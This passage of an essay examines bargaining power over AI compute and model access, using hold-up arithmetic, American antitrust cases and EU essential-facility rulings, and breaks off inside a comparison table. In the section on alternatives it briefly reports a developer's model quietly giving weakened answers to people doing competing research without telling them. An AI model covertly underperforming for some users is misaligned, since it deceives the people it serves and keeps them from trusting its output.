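# Legitimate and Abusive Bargaining Power over AI Compute and Model Access

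## How bargaining power over compute and models arises

Bargaining power is the ability to obtain better terms because the other side would lose more if there were no deal. In artificial intelligence, it belongs mainly to the few firms that control compute (the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run AI models) or the strongest models. These firms decide who gets large amounts of compute and who may use the strongest models, and they can set conditions, raise prices or end supply.

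Some of those conditions concern money and others concern safety. A supplier can turn away a customer that will not pay or one that will not vet its users. Anyone designing a safety regime (the laws, agreements and oversight bodies that aim to reduce serious harm from advanced AI) therefore has to decide which kinds of leverage to restrict, which to leave alone and which to rely on.

### From chip maker to user

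Chip designers and manufacturers such as NVIDIA and TSMC supply the hardware. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install it in data centres and rent out the capacity, and many also resell models. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent that capacity, train models on it and sell access to them. Their customers include deployers, which are companies that use another company's model to build products for end users, such as legal assistants or coding tools.

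In practice the AI supply chain is more like a network. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted ties between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. After filtering, the data covered about 4,500 organisations, with many links running in both directions or in circles. The best-connected tenth of firms accounted for 80% of established ties between companies, and for 85.5% in chips and compute. These figures are weak evidence about market shares, because they count reported relationships, not sales, and the search started from 36 large model providers. Cen and colleagues expect weighting by revenue to show more concentration.

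One firm may be another's supplier, investor and rival at once. Google has invested in Anthropic, supplies it with chips and competes with it through its Gemini models. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, rents compute to it, resells its models and increasingly competes with it for customers. SpaceX leases a data centre to Anthropic and, as ProMarket pointed out, has bought Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. Money can also return to the firm it came from. Cen and colleagues trace it from Microsoft to the Abu Dhabi company G42, from G42 to the investment firm MGX, which G42 helped to found, and from MGX to OpenAI, which has committed to buying a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A supplier with a stake in its customer has several ways to put pressure on it, but also has more to lose if the customer fails.

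Some AI firms depend far more than others on outside infrastructure and distribution. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contrasted Google, which owns data centres, models, applications and sales channels, with Anthropic, which relied largely on other firms' infrastructure and distribution. The brief also cited February 2024 figures that put Amazon's share of the world cloud market at 31%, Microsoft's at 24% and Google's at 11%.

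Others see a more open market. The consultancy Copenhagen Economics (2025) counted more than 100 providers of compute for generative AI and noted that buyers often combine several. CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025) judged that intense competition might last, though with some chokepoints, such as a user's access to its own usage history. But a customer's bargaining power depends on the alternatives available to it. The number of providers is a poor measure of those alternatives for a customer that needs a very large cluster next month or has already built everything around a single supplier.

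### Outside options, and a price worked through

A party's bargaining power depends on what it would get from its next-best alternative if the deal failed, which economists call its outside option. Suppose that over one contract term a deployer earns 100 from a product before paying for the model behind it, and the developer spends 40 serving that model, so the deal creates 60 in total. If the talks fail, the deployer can use another model and make a profit of 35, and the developer can sell the capacity elsewhere and make a profit of 10. The deal is therefore worth 60 − 35 − 10 = 15 more than no deal. If they split that gain equally, each side gets 7.5 more than its outside option, so the deployer keeps 42.5, the developer keeps 17.5, and the price is 57.5.

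The same result follows from a short formula. Write *V* for the deployer's revenue, *c* for the cost of serving the model, and *d* and *s* for the outside options of the deployer and the supplier. Then

price = ½ [(*V* − *d*) + (*c* + *s*)].

The first bracket is the most the deployer would pay (65), and the second is the least the supplier would accept (50). The price is halfway between them.

The deployer then signs and builds its software around the model, work that would cost 20 to repeat for another one. Before signing, it faced that cost with either supplier, so the 20 did not affect its choice. Once it has built around one supplier's model, it would have to spend the 20 again to switch, so its outside option falls from 35 to 15. The gain from agreement rises to 35, and at the next renewal the equal split gives a price of 67.5. The model and the cost of serving it have not changed,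 so the extra 10 comes entirely from what the deployer has sunk into the relationship. A supplier that uses such an investment to demand new terms is engaging in hold-up.

The 20 has real counterparts. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes how a deployer fine-tunes a closed model by training it further on specialist data. The deployer cleans its data, uploads it and pays to run the training on the developer's infrastructure. The tuned model stays there, and the deployer also pays for each use. For CoCounsel, a legal assistant, lawyers and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions. A firm in that position can take its questions to a competitor, but not the tuned model. Bundled developer tools have a similar effect, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes.

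Developers also become dependent on their own suppliers. *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, observes that once engineers have tuned a family of models to one type of chip, moving the models to another takes significant effort and may reduce performance. Anthropic has spread its work across chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA without an exclusive commitment to any of them, but the paper still describes its position as "managed dependence".

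Hold-up can occur without a monopoly. The standard account, *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian 1978), gives the example of a printer who leases a press to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The printer just breaks even, because the press costs $4,000 a day in fixed charges and $1,500 to run. The next-best publisher on the site would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can therefore push the rent down to just over $3,500 and still get its newspaper printed, taking up to $2,000 a day from the printer. This can happen even if both had dozens of potential partners at the start, because the installed press ties them together.

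Here the supplier is the victim, and AI suppliers run the same risk. Once a cloud provider has sunk money into a data centre built for one developer's needs, the developer can ask for a discount. Klein and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which the printer knows that the publisher cannot miss an edition and asks for a higher price, claiming breakdowns or unusual maintenance costs.

Long contracts and the prospect of losing future business offer some protection, but a threat to stop work can succeed even where a court would eventually condemn it, because a customer such as a newspaper cannot wait for the judgment. Some customers will pay for standby facilities they would otherwise not need, or avoid investments that tie them to one partner. By contrast, where a deployer can swap one model for another with comparable results, BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute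 Markets* expects prices to stay close to the provider's costs. In the example, a deployer whose alternative was worth 50 would pay 50, just enough to cover the cost of service and what the developer could earn elsewhere.

### Taking the advantage as safety terms

The supplier can also ask for things other than money. Suppose that at renewal the developer leaves the price at 57.5 but requires the deployer to vet its users, keep logs and report misuse, which costs the deployer 10. The deployer ends up with 32.5, the same as it would have kept at the higher price. It will accept, since leaving would bring it only 15. Before it built the integrations it would have refused, because it could then have had 35 from another supplier.

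| | Before integration | After: leverage taken as money | After: leverage taken as safety terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's outside option | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Price | 57.5 | 67.5 | 57.5 |
| Deployer's cost of safety measures | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Deployer keeps | 42.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Supplier keeps | 17.5 | 27.5 | 17.5 |

A deployer's dependence on a model supplier therefore lets the supplier both raise prices and enforce safety conditions. If a regulator removed the barriers to switching models, the deployer could escape the higher price, but it could also escape the safety vetting unless rival suppliers required it too.

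The exact numbers depend on a contested assumption about how people bargain. The conventional approach gives each side its outside option plus a share of the gain. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) objected to this approach in *An outside option experiment*. They argued that an outside option affects the deal only if a party would really leave to take it, and their laboratory experiment supported that prediction over the conventional one. If the two parties are equally patient and earn nothing while they argue, they start from an even split of the whole 60, which gives each 30 at a price of 70. Before integration, the deployer would reject 30 because it can get 35 elsewhere, so the supplier has to lower the price to 65. After integration, the deployer can get only 15 elsewhere and would not leave, so the price rises to 70. The increase is 5 rather than 10. Lock-in still raises the price,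 but small improvements in the deployer's alternatives don't help it unless they make leaving worthwhile.

### Four sources of leverage

Investment is the most visible source of bargaining power. A firm that puts money into a partner can ask for rights in return, and a partner that needs the money to keep operating has poor alternatives to accepting. According to Corrigan, Microsoft agreed in January 2023 to put $10 billion in cash and cloud credits into OpenAI. OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider, gave it an exclusive licence to use OpenAI's models in Microsoft products, and promised it 75% of OpenAI's profits until Microsoft had recovered its investment and 49% after that. The parties have since loosened the arrangement so that OpenAI may use other clouds for some of its work, while Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032.

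Foresight, which means committing to capacity or technology before others see the need, is hard to tell from luck. SpaceX had a data centre to lease to Anthropic in May 2026 because Elon Musk's AI business had built one in 2024 for its own chatbot. The chatbot never used all of its capacity, as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (2026). The business had overestimated demand for its own product, and the surplus became valuable because a competitor was short of compute.

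Market dominance is a legal term for having enough market power to act largely independently of competitors and customers. Economic dependence is a narrower term for one customer's lack of reasonable alternatives to one supplier, even if that supplier is not dominant. The deployer in the worked example depends on a developer that may have several strong competitors.

The power to end access comes partly from physical control of hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls compute "excludable" because whoever holds the hardware can keep others from using it, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to contain once they are out. A developer that runs a closed model on machines it controls can similarly cut off access to the model. It gives up this power with an open-weight model, which others can download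 and run without its continuing permission.

A sudden cut-off hurts a deployer far more than an orderly departure. The deployer in the earlier example would have to repeat 20 of integration work if it switched. If a cut-off also took its product offline for half the contract term, it could clear only 17.5 elsewhere instead of 35, which would not cover the 20. It would do better to close the product, so its outside option would be zero and the equal-split price would rise from 67.5 to 75. Enough notice to switch without an interruption would bring the price back to 67.5.

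One source of bargaining power often produces another. Microsoft's investment secured exclusivity, but Corrigan doubts that the company could have won its 2023 terms without already owning one of the largest clouds. Meta escaped dependence on cloud providers by spending about $27 billion on data centres in 2024, money that Corrigan thinks it could hardly have found without its social media business. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) describes a longer sequence. Alliances of cloud providers and developers use investors' capital to hold prices down and expand capacity, and customers respond by building the models deep into their operations. Those integrations give force to a later threat to end access. Kshirsagar and Chen leave open whether the lock-in would survive if the spending proved unsustainable. If the lock-in survived, a position that began with risky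 spending of investors' money could become dominance, and anyone who wanted to excuse leverage because of its origin would have to decide which stage counts as the origin.

### Having power, using it and abusing it

A supplier has power whenever its customer's alternatives are poor, even if neither mentions it. It uses that power when it gets something the customer concedes only because it has no better alternative, such as the price of 67.5 or the vetting requirement that costs the deployer 10. Abuse is a use of power that breaks some standard of acceptable conduct. That standard can't be derived from the arithmetic, since the deployer loses the same 10 whether or not the requirement is abusive.

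Corrigan similarly distinguishes reliance on large technology companies, which is "not inherently problematic", from the problematic conduct it allows: raising prices arbitrarily, changing the terms of use to harm particular developers, or cutting off a customer whose product competes with their own. The printer who invents a breakdown to extract a higher rent is easier to judge, because he is lying. Most disputes over AI supply are less clear, since a firm may have both a sound safety reason and a commercial motive for the same decision.

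Bargaining power changes behaviour even when nobody uses it. A deployer that fears being cut off may pay to keep a second model ready. That protects the deployer against a price rise, but it also makes a supplier's threat to stop service less effective if the supplier later tries to enforce a safety condition.

The main positions on how to respond to this bargaining power differ over how a firm gained it, what the firm uses it to demand, and who may judge whether the demand is acceptable. People who would leave earned advantages alone care most about how the firm gained its power. Those who worry about dependence reply that a deployer with no other supplier is equally dependent whether its supplier got ahead by skill, money or chance. People who see control over access as a safety tool care most about what the firm demands. They consider requiring a customer to vet its users different from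 charging it more, provided that safety is the real reason for the requirement.

Agreement on the first two points would not settle the third, which is who decides. Musk has said that SpaceX may take its compute back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, and the software developer Simon Willison remarked that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. A court, regulator or arbitrator could decide instead, but each would need access to the facts and time to examine them, and a supplier that believes a model is dangerous may not want to wait.

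## The case for leaving earned advantages alone

People who would leave earned advantages alone see higher prices as the reward for training a better model than competitors, or for paying for data centres when nobody was sure they would fill. They think a regulator should step in only if a supplier keeps rivals out by some means other than offering a better deal, which lawyers call exclusionary conduct. American judges have worked out something close to this position over a century of cases in other industries, including aluminium and telephones.

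### How American courts drew the line

The cases arose under the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition statute. Section 2 makes it an offence to "monopolize" a market and leaves the courts to define the term.

Colgate & Company sold soap and toilet products to shops and sent them letters and telegrams setting the prices they should charge. According to Quimbee's case brief, *United States v. Colgate & Co*, it put shops that undercut those prices on a suspended list and refused to supply them. The government prosecuted and lost. In *United States v. Colgate & Co* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a private manufacturer may announce resale prices in advance and refuse to deal with anyone who ignores them, provided it does not intend to create or maintain a monopoly. The Court read the indictment as alleging only that Colgate had decided for itself whom to supply, not that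 it had bound the shops by agreement. The same freedom would seem to cover a developer in a competitive market that supplies only deployers who vet their users.

Defenders of earned advantages most often quote a phrase from *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, a case that the defendant, Alcoa, lost. Judge Learned Hand (1945) wrote that one producer may outlast its competitors "merely by virtue of his superior skill, foresight and industry", and that the law should not turn on a firm for winning after it was urged to compete. Alcoa had held patent rights that kept others out of aluminium smelting until 1909. It had also signed restrictive contracts with power companies and foreign producers, and a court order struck down several of these contracts in 1912. Alcoa remained the only American maker of new aluminium ingot for the next 28 years.

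Hand was willing to assume that Alcoa had behaved honourably after 1912, and he accepted that its profits had been only about 10% of capital, but he still found against it. Its output had grown from less than 42 million pounds in 1912 to about 327 million in 1934, and he reasoned that nothing had forced it to keep "doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field". He reserved the exception for firms that "do not seek, but cannot avoid, the control of a market". Hand had listed foresight among the excuses, yet he condemned Alcoa for acting on it by building capacity before demand arrived, which is what matters most in AI supply.

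Alcoa's share of the market depended on what Judge Hand counted. He reached more than 90% by including the ingot that Alcoa turned into products itself and leaving out recycled metal. Other methods gave 64% or 33%. Hand thought 90% was enough for a monopoly, 64% doubtful and 33% too little. A court would face similar choices in deciding whether a cloud provider's share includes the compute it uses for its own models, or whether open-weight and closed models belong in the same market. According to the Southern District of New York's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1950), Hand's court ordered no immediate remedy for the ingot monopoly because the government still owned large aluminium plants from the war, which left the industry's future uncertain.

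Later courts were less suspicious of growth. In *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966), Justice Douglas set out a two-part test for illegal monopoly. A firm must have monopoly power, and it must have acquired or maintained that power wilfully, rather than grown through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell clearly met both parts. The company, which made plumbing supplies and fire sprinklers, controlled three firms with over 87% of the accredited business in alarms that alert a staffed central station. Those firms had bought about 30 alarm businesses, divided up territories under agreements that went back to 1906, and cut prices where they met competition. The Supreme Court upheld an order that Grinnell give up all three.

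Under the Grinnell test, a firm does not have to show that it deserved its position, because the test allows power gained by historic accident. But the test also covers how a firm maintains its power, so a developer that gained its lead with a better model can still break the law in how it keeps that lead.

The leading example of an unlawful refusal to deal comes from Aspen, Colorado. Ski Co. owned three of the resort's four mountains, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint six-day ticket and usually split the revenue according to where people skied, which gave Highlands between 13.2% and 18.5% in the four seasons to 1977. For the 1978–79 season Ski Co. offered a fixed 12.5%, and one of its directors later admitted that he had wanted to make Highlands an offer it could not accept. Highlands refused, and Ski Co. ended the joint ticket. Ski Co. then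 would not sell Highlands lift tickets even at full retail price, and it rejected vouchers backed by money in a local bank. Highlands' market share fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years.

In *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), a jury put Highlands' losses at $2.5 million, which the trial court tripled. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in an opinion by Justice Stevens. Ski Co. had turned away sales that would have cost it nothing and had offered no efficiency reason for doing so. The jury could conclude that Ski Co. was giving up money in the short run to weaken a rival.

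In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court placed the Aspen decision "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon owned New York's local telephone network, and a 1996 statute required it to share parts of the network with competitors. In late 1999 the competitors complained that many of their customers' orders were going unfilled. Regulators investigated, and Verizon had to pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought its telephone service from one of them, AT&T, then sued Verizon for monopolisation and lost.

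Justice Scalia's opinion in Verizon v. Trinko gives the clearest legal statement of the incentive argument. The chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a while, attracts the talent and risk-taking that lead to new products. If the law makes a firm share the source of its advantage, the firm may invest less, and so may its rivals, who can wait and use what it has built. Courts would also have to set the price and terms of sharing, which they do badly, and talks between competitors might turn into collusion. Scalia distinguished Aspen Skiing because Ski Co. had once cooperated voluntarily with its rival, Highlands, and later refused to sell it lift tickets that it already sold to the public.

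The ruling protects AI suppliers less than it first seems to. A developer that sells model access to anyone but then refuses one competitor looks more like Ski Co. than like Verizon, which offered the shared parts of its network only because a statute required it to. The U.S. Supreme Court also relied on the fact that telephone regulators had already fined Verizon and were monitoring it. The justices accepted that the benefits of antitrust enforcement outweigh its disadvantages where no regulator plays that role, and AI suppliers have no comparable regulator.

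New York, twelve other states and the District of Columbia had proposed a stricter rule in a brief posted by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2020). They argued that a refusal to deal with rivals could be unlawful if it was likely to maintain or extend monopoly power and was not needed for an overriding gain in efficiency. Shulman, in *Refusals to Deal*, thought that the Trinko ruling and another in 2009 had together cast serious doubt on the older limits on monopolists.

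Even the stricter rule would apply only to firms that have monopoly power or are close to it. It would not help a deployer that has built its product around one of several competing developers. Economic-dependence laws in other countries try to fill that gap.

### Building before the demand arrives

The incentive argument is easiest to judge with numbers. Suppose a cloud provider can build a data centre for 100 before it knows how much compute customers will want. There is a 40% chance of a shortage, when it can rent out the capacity for 200, and a 60% chance of a glut, when it gets 50. A regulator might later decide that charging 200 in a shortage is unfair and cap the price.

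| | Revenue in a shortage | Revenue in a glut | Expected revenue | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 200 | 50 | 110 | 10 |
| Cap at cost | 100 | 50 | 70 | −30 |
| Cap at 175 | 175 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

A price cap at cost during a shortage lets a provider recover its costs for that period, but not its losses from years when its data center is half empty. A provider that expects such a cap will not build, so customers will have no capacity to share. This is a strong argument against judging a price by comparing it with cost after demand is known.

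The incentive argument is weaker against other limits. In the example, the data centre would still be worth building under any cap above 175, or under a safety duty that cost the provider less than 25 in a shortage, such as checking who its largest customers are. People who invoke incentives against every condition on supply need to show that each condition costs enough to change the decision to build, and in AI nobody outside the companies knows those margins well.

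Anthropic's experience in early 2026 shows how hard it is to predict demand. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at a rate of 80 times a year (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). The company had planned for 10 times. At a steady rate, 80-fold annual growth means roughly tripling in three months, while 10-fold growth means multiplying by about 1.8. If Anthropic had bought exactly the compute its plan called for, it would have had about 60% of what its customers wanted by the end of the quarter.

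It imposed usage limits, which annoyed those customers, and then leased all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The capacity was due within the month, sooner than any new data centre could have been built. Defenders of earned advantages would argue that firms will keep spare capacity only if they can profit from it in a year like 2026.

SpaceX is an awkward example of foresight, though, because it had spare capacity only after misjudging demand for its own chatbot. Under the Grinnell test, an advantage gained that way would be no worse than one gained by skill. But the effect on incentives is different, because a reward that nobody expected cannot have persuaded anyone to build. It can only encourage the next builder, who has now seen that surplus compute can be sold. Anthropic's shortage also didn't give SpaceX all the bargaining power. Axios pointed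 out that SpaceX was about to go public and, without a tenant, might have had to write off billions of dollars of unused chips.

A deployer that expects the price to rise once it is locked in, as happened in the previous section's example, will integrate less. A rule against such price rises would therefore encourage deployers to invest, even as it discouraged their suppliers from investing. The usual reply is that a deployer can negotiate a fixed price or a long notice period before it commits, and courts need only enforce the contract. This works for a large customer with several bidders, but not for a small one that has to accept standard terms.

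Hand also doubted that a secure monopolist keeps innovating, and wrote that many people believe "immunity from competition is a narcotic". Both he and Scalia made claims about how firms behave without citing any measurements. Their disagreement matters for AI because people could argue that a rule protecting suppliers' profits would produce more compute, or that a rule protecting rivals' access would.

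### When a supplier pays for its customer's growth

Suppliers paid for some of the capacity that firms now hold. Kirkwood (2025) recounts in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* that Britain's competition authority found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The French authority was concerned about Nvidia's investments in cloud providers that specialise in AI. If a cloud provider spends that money on Nvidia's chips, the financing is circular, and critics doubt that either firm has earned its resulting position.

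Suppose a chip maker invests 10 in a cloud provider, which spends the 10 on chips that cost 3 to make. The chip maker has paid 3 for a stake that would cost any other investor 10. It can therefore outbid other investors, or accept the same stake and also ask for favourable terms. Its discount comes from the profit margin on its chips, not from better judgement of the cloud provider's prospects. The discount disappears if chips are so scarce that someone else would have paid 10 for the same ones, because the chip maker has then given up that sale.

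The chip maker can argue that it earned its margin by designing a chip that sells for three times its cost, and that it loses money if the cloud provider fails. Sellers in many industries lend to their buyers. The Grinnell test depends on how a firm acquired and kept its power, and a risky investment can count as business acumen no matter who supplied the cash.

That defence covers only the money, not a promise to buy from nobody else or a better place in the queue for scarce chips. Such terms could lead a rival cloud provider to lose customers however well it was run. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that American investigators have explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered larger allocations of AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and its processors based on technology from the start-up Groq. If that happened, a court could rule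 against it without deciding whether circular finance is fair. A regulator would do better to look for such terms than to trace where every dollar came from.

### Alternatives instead of rules

Many who would leave earned advantages alone also argue that customers with alternatives need little legal protection. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist formerly at Google Brain, applied this argument to recent events in a June 2026 essay. Anthropic had just released a model, Claude Fable 5, with restrictions on using it to build competing language models. At first it weakened the model's answers to people doing such research without telling them, but after protests it agreed to make the intervention visible. The US government then required a licence for any foreign national to use the model, and Anthropic switched it off worldwide.

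Ng thought both had shown customers how easily someone else could take their access away. He argued that a platform succeeds when developers trust it to stay stable, so a supplier that abruptly changes its rules drives them to look for alternatives that nobody can shut off. He expected governments to react similarly, and pointed to China's chip industry, which had progressed slowly until the United States restricted its supplies. Ng still wanted laws to keep competition fair. He also admitted that training frontier models is difficult and that the new efforts might not succeed.

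An open-weight model is the clearest alternative, because the developer cannot withdraw a copy that a deployer already holds. It protects the deployer as soon as the supplier cuts off access, long before a court could hear a complaint, and nobody has to prove why the supplier acted. It can also lower the price of the closed model by improving the deployer's outside option.

The best open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, and people tend to state the gap in months. A deployer needs to know how much revenue it would lose by using the older model, and the same gap can mean different losses for different deployers. Suppose two deployers each earn 100 with a closed model, no other closed model is available, and the open-weight model is six months behind and costs 45 to run and 20 to integrate. A deployer that summarises legal documents might still earn 90 with the open-weight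 model, which leaves 25 after those costs. A coding tool whose users notice every mistake might earn 60, which is less than the 65 in costs, so its alternative is to close. With the supplier's figures unchanged, the equal-split price is 62.5 for the first and 75 for the second.

Waiting also helps the legal service more than the coding tool. Six months later, the open-weight model can do what the closed one did at the start, which may be all the legal service needs. The coding tool's competitors will by then be using a newer closed model, so the tool remains as dependent on closed models as before. Even so, a weaker model can keep either product running through a sudden cut-off, which matters a lot to a firm that would otherwise lose its customers within days.

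A deployer that can switch models may also escape its supplier's safety conditions. Ng accepted Anthropic's limits on hacking and biological weapons but objected to its limits on competing research. A deployer that moves to an open-weight model can avoid both sets of limits.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

A deployer that switches to an open-weight model still has to find the model and needs chips to run it. Many developers find such models on Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million of them and has 18 million users. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would keep supporting other firms' chips and clouds and that nobody would need Nvidia compute to use it. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reported the argument for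 the deal, that Nvidia's backing could strengthen American open models against Chinese ones. It also reported a common worry that Nvidia could keep its promise and still arrange for models on the site to run fastest on its own chips.

In late October, two unnamed people told Reuters that US Justice Department officials had asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point for AI". The Reuters report, published by NDTV as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, notes that an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

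European officials are also examining Nvidia's promise of neutrality, but they may have trouble reviewing the Hugging Face deal. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) explains that a merger normally needs EU approval only if at least two of the firms each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU, and Hugging Face's revenue is about $150 million a year. Nvidia has challenged the EU's review of an earlier purchase below the threshold, that of the Israeli start-up Run:ai. At the start of December 2026, the European Court of Justice was due to rule on that challenge within the month, and a victory for Nvidia could make it harder for the EU to review the Hugging Face deal.

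The Grinnell decision does not settle whether Nvidia's purchase is legitimate, because Grinnell's companies bought their own competitors, whereas Hugging Face does not make chips. Supporters can argue that the deal removes no rival from the chip market, while opponents can argue that Nvidia is using chip profits to buy influence over the site where developers choose what to run, rather than earning it by building a better site.

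Models already in circulation are fairly safe because other sites can host copies. Nvidia would instead influence which models developers see first and which chips run them best. Bologa reports that ten civil society groups wrote to European competition authorities, fearing that dependence on one company's chips would replace dependence on another's models. American courts might struggle to find that unlawful. If Nvidia tunes the site's software so that models run faster on its hardware, rival chip makers are put at a disadvantage, but Nvidia's customers also get a better product, which is the kind of advantage the Grinnell test protects.

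## The case for limiting dependence whatever its origin

The outcome of the Grinnell test depends on how a supplier gained and kept its position. People who want to limit dependence start instead with what a supplier can do to customers who have no other supplier.

### Property as the power to refuse

The classic argument comes from Robert Hale's *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). Hale, who taught law at Columbia University, was answering the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to stop private people from compelling one another and otherwise to leave most economic matters alone.

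Hale replied that a government already compels people when it protects property. The law forbids anyone to eat a bag of peanuts without its owner's consent, and the owner charges five cents for that consent. A buyer who dislikes the price can go without or try another owner. A worker with no property is in the same position but has far more at stake. The law forbids him to eat other people's food or farm their land, so he has to accept some employer's terms. The harder it is for him to find another job, the more an employer can demand.

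Owners do not have all the power, because they need their customers' cash and their workers' labour. Hale saw everyone's earnings as the result of this mutual pressure: "Income is the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons." In the worked example, the developer's weapon is its right to refuse access, and the deployer pays the developer 67.5 not to use it. The state backs that refusal through contract law, trade secret law and laws against unauthorised access to computers.

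Hale used "coercive" to describe pressure, without implying that the pressure was wrong. He compared paying a factory owner with paying a tobacco tax, and argued that whether the owner had provided a service affects only whether the owner deserves the money. The customer pays under pressure either way. A developer's foresight could likewise justify its profits without making its customers any freer to refuse.

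Hale's argument answers the claim that a regulator who changes a supplier's terms is interfering with a purely voluntary bargain, since the state had already shaped that bargain by enforcing property rights. But the argument cannot identify which terms to limit, because by Hale's definition nearly every price, including the price of peanuts, is coercive.

### Living at a supplier's discretion

The philosopher Philip Pettit offered a narrower test in *Republicanism* (1997), defining domination as the capacity to interfere in another person's choices at will, without having to consider that person's interests. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but the slave still depends on his permission and has good reason to flatter him and watch his moods.

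A deployer may behave similarly long before its supplier threatens anything, by staying out of a market the supplier could enter or keeping quiet about bad treatment. The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) point out in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that businesses may be afraid to report the platforms they depend on. A regulator that waits for complaints could therefore hear least from the most dependent customers.

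Pettit saw two remedies, which were to give the weaker party comparable power or to put the stronger party under rules that someone else enforces. For a deployer, the first would mean having a workable alternative model, and the second would mean having an outside body that could review a decision to cut off access. Neither would necessarily reduce the supplier's profits. A developer that charges a high price under a fixed contract with long notice has less power of this kind than one that charges a low price on terms it can change overnight.

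Pettit was concerned with people, though, and a software company with wealthy investors is not much like a slave. The argument applies better to those who rely on the company, such as its employees or the patients of a hospital that uses its product. Pettit's later article *Freedom in the Market* (2006) also denies that exchange is domination in itself, although it argues for limits on exchange. His account therefore supports protecting customers who cannot realistically leave, but gives much less support for protecting those who merely dislike the price.

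### When European law compels supply

Lawyers use the term "essential facility" for something that a dominant firm controls and its rivals cannot do without. In the leading European case, Oscar Bronner, who published the small Austrian daily *Der Standard*, wanted a much larger publisher, Mediaprint, to carry it on the country's only nationwide early-morning home-delivery network. According to Noerr's *Easier access to (non-)essential digital platforms and other facilities under EU antitrust* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice established in its 1998 judgment that refusing access to essential infrastructure can be an abuse of dominance.

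Bronner still lost, because the Court set three demanding conditions. The refusal had to be likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that wanted access, it had to lack an objective justification, and the network had to be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. But Bronner could sell his paper by post and through shops and kiosks. He also could not rely on his paper being too small to afford its own network, because he had to show that a second network would be unprofitable even for a publisher with a circulation like Mediaprint's.

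Most deployers would fail that test as well. A legal assistant that loses its preferred model can usually run on another one, even if it works less well and costs more.

The Court's Android Auto judgment of February 2025 made some claims easier. Android Auto shows phone apps on a car's screen, and the energy company Enel wanted it to work with JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking’s refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025). Drivers could still use JuicePass on their phones, so it was hard to argue that the app was shut out. The authority nevertheless tried to fit the case to Bronner by arguing that drivers had no other convenient and safe option at the wheel, according to *Android Auto (C-233/23)* (Castillo de la Torre,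 2025), a talk by a European Commission lawyer giving his personal views.

The Court of Justice dropped the indispensability condition for cases of this kind. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains that the court contrasted Mediaprint's network, which the publisher built for its own newspapers, with a digital platform built for other companies to use. Refusing access to such a platform can be abusive even if access would only make the other company's app more attractive. The platform's owner may have to develop the connection in return for appropriate payment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the owner can still refuse if it has no template for that category of app and making the connection would compromise the platform's security or integrity.

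A model that a developer sells to thousands of outside companies looks more like Android Auto than Mediaprint's network, while a model it keeps for its own products, or a data centre it built for its own training, looks more like the network. A dominant developer that opens its model to others could therefore take on a duty to supply that it could have avoided by keeping the model to itself.

### Laws that do not require dominance

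Both European rulings apply only to dominant firms, and a court might find that no developer is dominant while several compete. Japan, Germany and France also have laws about the relationship between two particular firms.

| Rule | What the authority or claimant has to prove | Is dominance necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: *Bronner* | Access is indispensable, refusal would eliminate the rival's competition, and there is no objective justification | Yes |
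| EU: *Android Auto* | The owner built the platform for others to use, and its refusal harms competition without a valid security or technical reason | Yes |
| Japan: abuse of superior bargaining position | The weaker firm would suffer serious harm if it lost the business, and the stronger firm used this to impose a disadvantage that is unjust by normal business standards | No |
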